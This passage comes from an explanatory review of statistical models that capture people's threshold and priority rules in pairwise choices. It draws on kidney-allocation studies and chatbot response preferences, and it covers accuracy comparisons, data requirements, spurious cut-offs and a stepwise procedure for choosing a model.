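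$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\!\left( \sum_k h_k(x_k) - h_k(y_k) \right),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic one. A straight line for $h_k$ gives an ordinary weight, a flat line means the person ignores the attribute, and a step gives a cut-off at whatever point fits best. In the tests, the curves could only rise or only fall. This is an additive utility, so recoding explains why it can reproduce cut-offs. Cousins and colleagues also allow one attribute to change how the others count. For example, a user might care about brevity only in responses without errors.

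They tested the model on data from two studies, in which 15 and 40 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They also simulated five people who used rules that participants had described in interviews, such as giving a point to any patient who had waited more than six years. They fitted the model to each person separately, using 70 percent of the choices for training and the rest for testing.

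| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Learning the editing rules improved on logistic regression by 4 points for the simulated people, who used thresholds by design. For real people, the improvement was at most 1 point, with standard deviations of 5 to 6 points. Either few participants used rules that a linear model approximates badly, or such rules rarely changed which patient they chose.

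The curves can still be informative. For one participant, the model was only slightly more accurate than logistic regression, at 78 against 76 percent. But its curves showed that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and that the years of life a transplant would add mattered only for patients with no dependents. A participant could confirm or correct these findings. Cousins and colleagues note that studies with real users still have to test whether people understand and trust such models.

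### What the extra flexibility costs

The main difficulty is collecting enough data. The smartphone rankings supplied between 183 and 496 pairs per person, and LORI's tests used at least 1,000 comparisons. Few chatbot users will make that many, and six PRISM conversations per person were too few even for reliable linear weights. An analyst can group similar users, as Jedidi and Kohli did, and estimate one rule per group. But a group of nine people gives little information about how a tenth will choose, and a user whose cut-off lies between those of two groups will be assigned the wrong cut-off.

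Searching for cut-offs also turns up false ones. If an analyst tests one cut-off on each of seven unrelated attributes that have none, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level. Trying several positions on each attribute raises the chance further. BIC gives some protection. A pass-or-fail term adds two parameters, the penalty and the cut-off, so with 100 choices it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 4.6 to improve the BIC.

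Rules that change with the prompt make both problems worse. If a user has made 100 choices, fitting a separate rule to each of five kinds of request leaves 20 choices per rule. Keeping the same weights throughout and letting only the cut-off vary requires fewer choices. Hüyük and colleagues showed in a simulation that LORI can learn the age at which doctors switch from one treatment priority to another from 1,000 comparisons, but they had specified in advance that age mattered and what form the switch took. Discovering which feature of a prompt causes the switch would be harder.

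### Using a neural network instead

A large enough neural network can learn cut-offs, priorities and combinations without anyone specifying them. With plenty of pooled data, this is a serious argument that the models above are unnecessary. A network that scores responses also takes the text itself as input, so it can use information that the measured attributes leave out and that a rule over those attributes would therefore miss.

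The argument is weaker when a model is fitted to one person's choices. In the kidney studies, a network trained separately for each person was 1 and 3 points less accurate than logistic regression. On the simulated people, it did better than logistic regression but not as well as the editing rules. These were small networks trained from scratch, so a network that learns from many users and then adapts to one might do better. But it would still have to estimate an unusual person's cut-off from a few choices, or from the choices of other users who may not share it.

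Predictions about new options are a bigger concern. Suppose a user has rejected responses with an accuracy of 4 but has never seen one with an accuracy of 1. A model with a floor will rank that response low too. A network may not, unless the developer builds in the assumption that more accuracy never makes a response worse. The tumour example shows how far two models can diverge where there are no data, even when they agree almost everywhere else. The simpler model's prediction depends on whether its assumed rule is right, but an analyst can state that rule in a sentence and check it with the user.

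### Choosing a model

An analyst can work through the options in order of cost.

1. Fit linear weights and predict some held-out conflict pairs. Stay with the linear model if it makes about as many mistakes as its own probabilities imply, and if the options it will have to rank resemble those in the data.

2. Add one cut-off if the mistakes cluster below a certain score on one attribute. Collect at least five choices on each side of the suspected cut-off, and keep the new term only if it improves predictions on choices that weren't used to find it. Add a second cut-off only if the first leaves a similar cluster of mistakes.

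3. Model an order if one attribute keeps deciding the choice even when the other response is much better on everything else, or if the user ignores small gaps but not large ones. The greedoid method suits yes/no features, and LORI suits continuous scores. To estimate a tolerance, the data need gaps both smaller and larger than it.

4. Ask the person if there are only a few dozen choices, if no options fall near the suspected limit, or if two models fit equally well but disagree about an option the system may recommend. Then test the answer with a few pairs. If the user sometimes accepts a response below her stated limit and is happy with that choice on reflection, a finite penalty describes her better than a strict screen.

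When a wrong recommendation could do serious harm, asking should come first.
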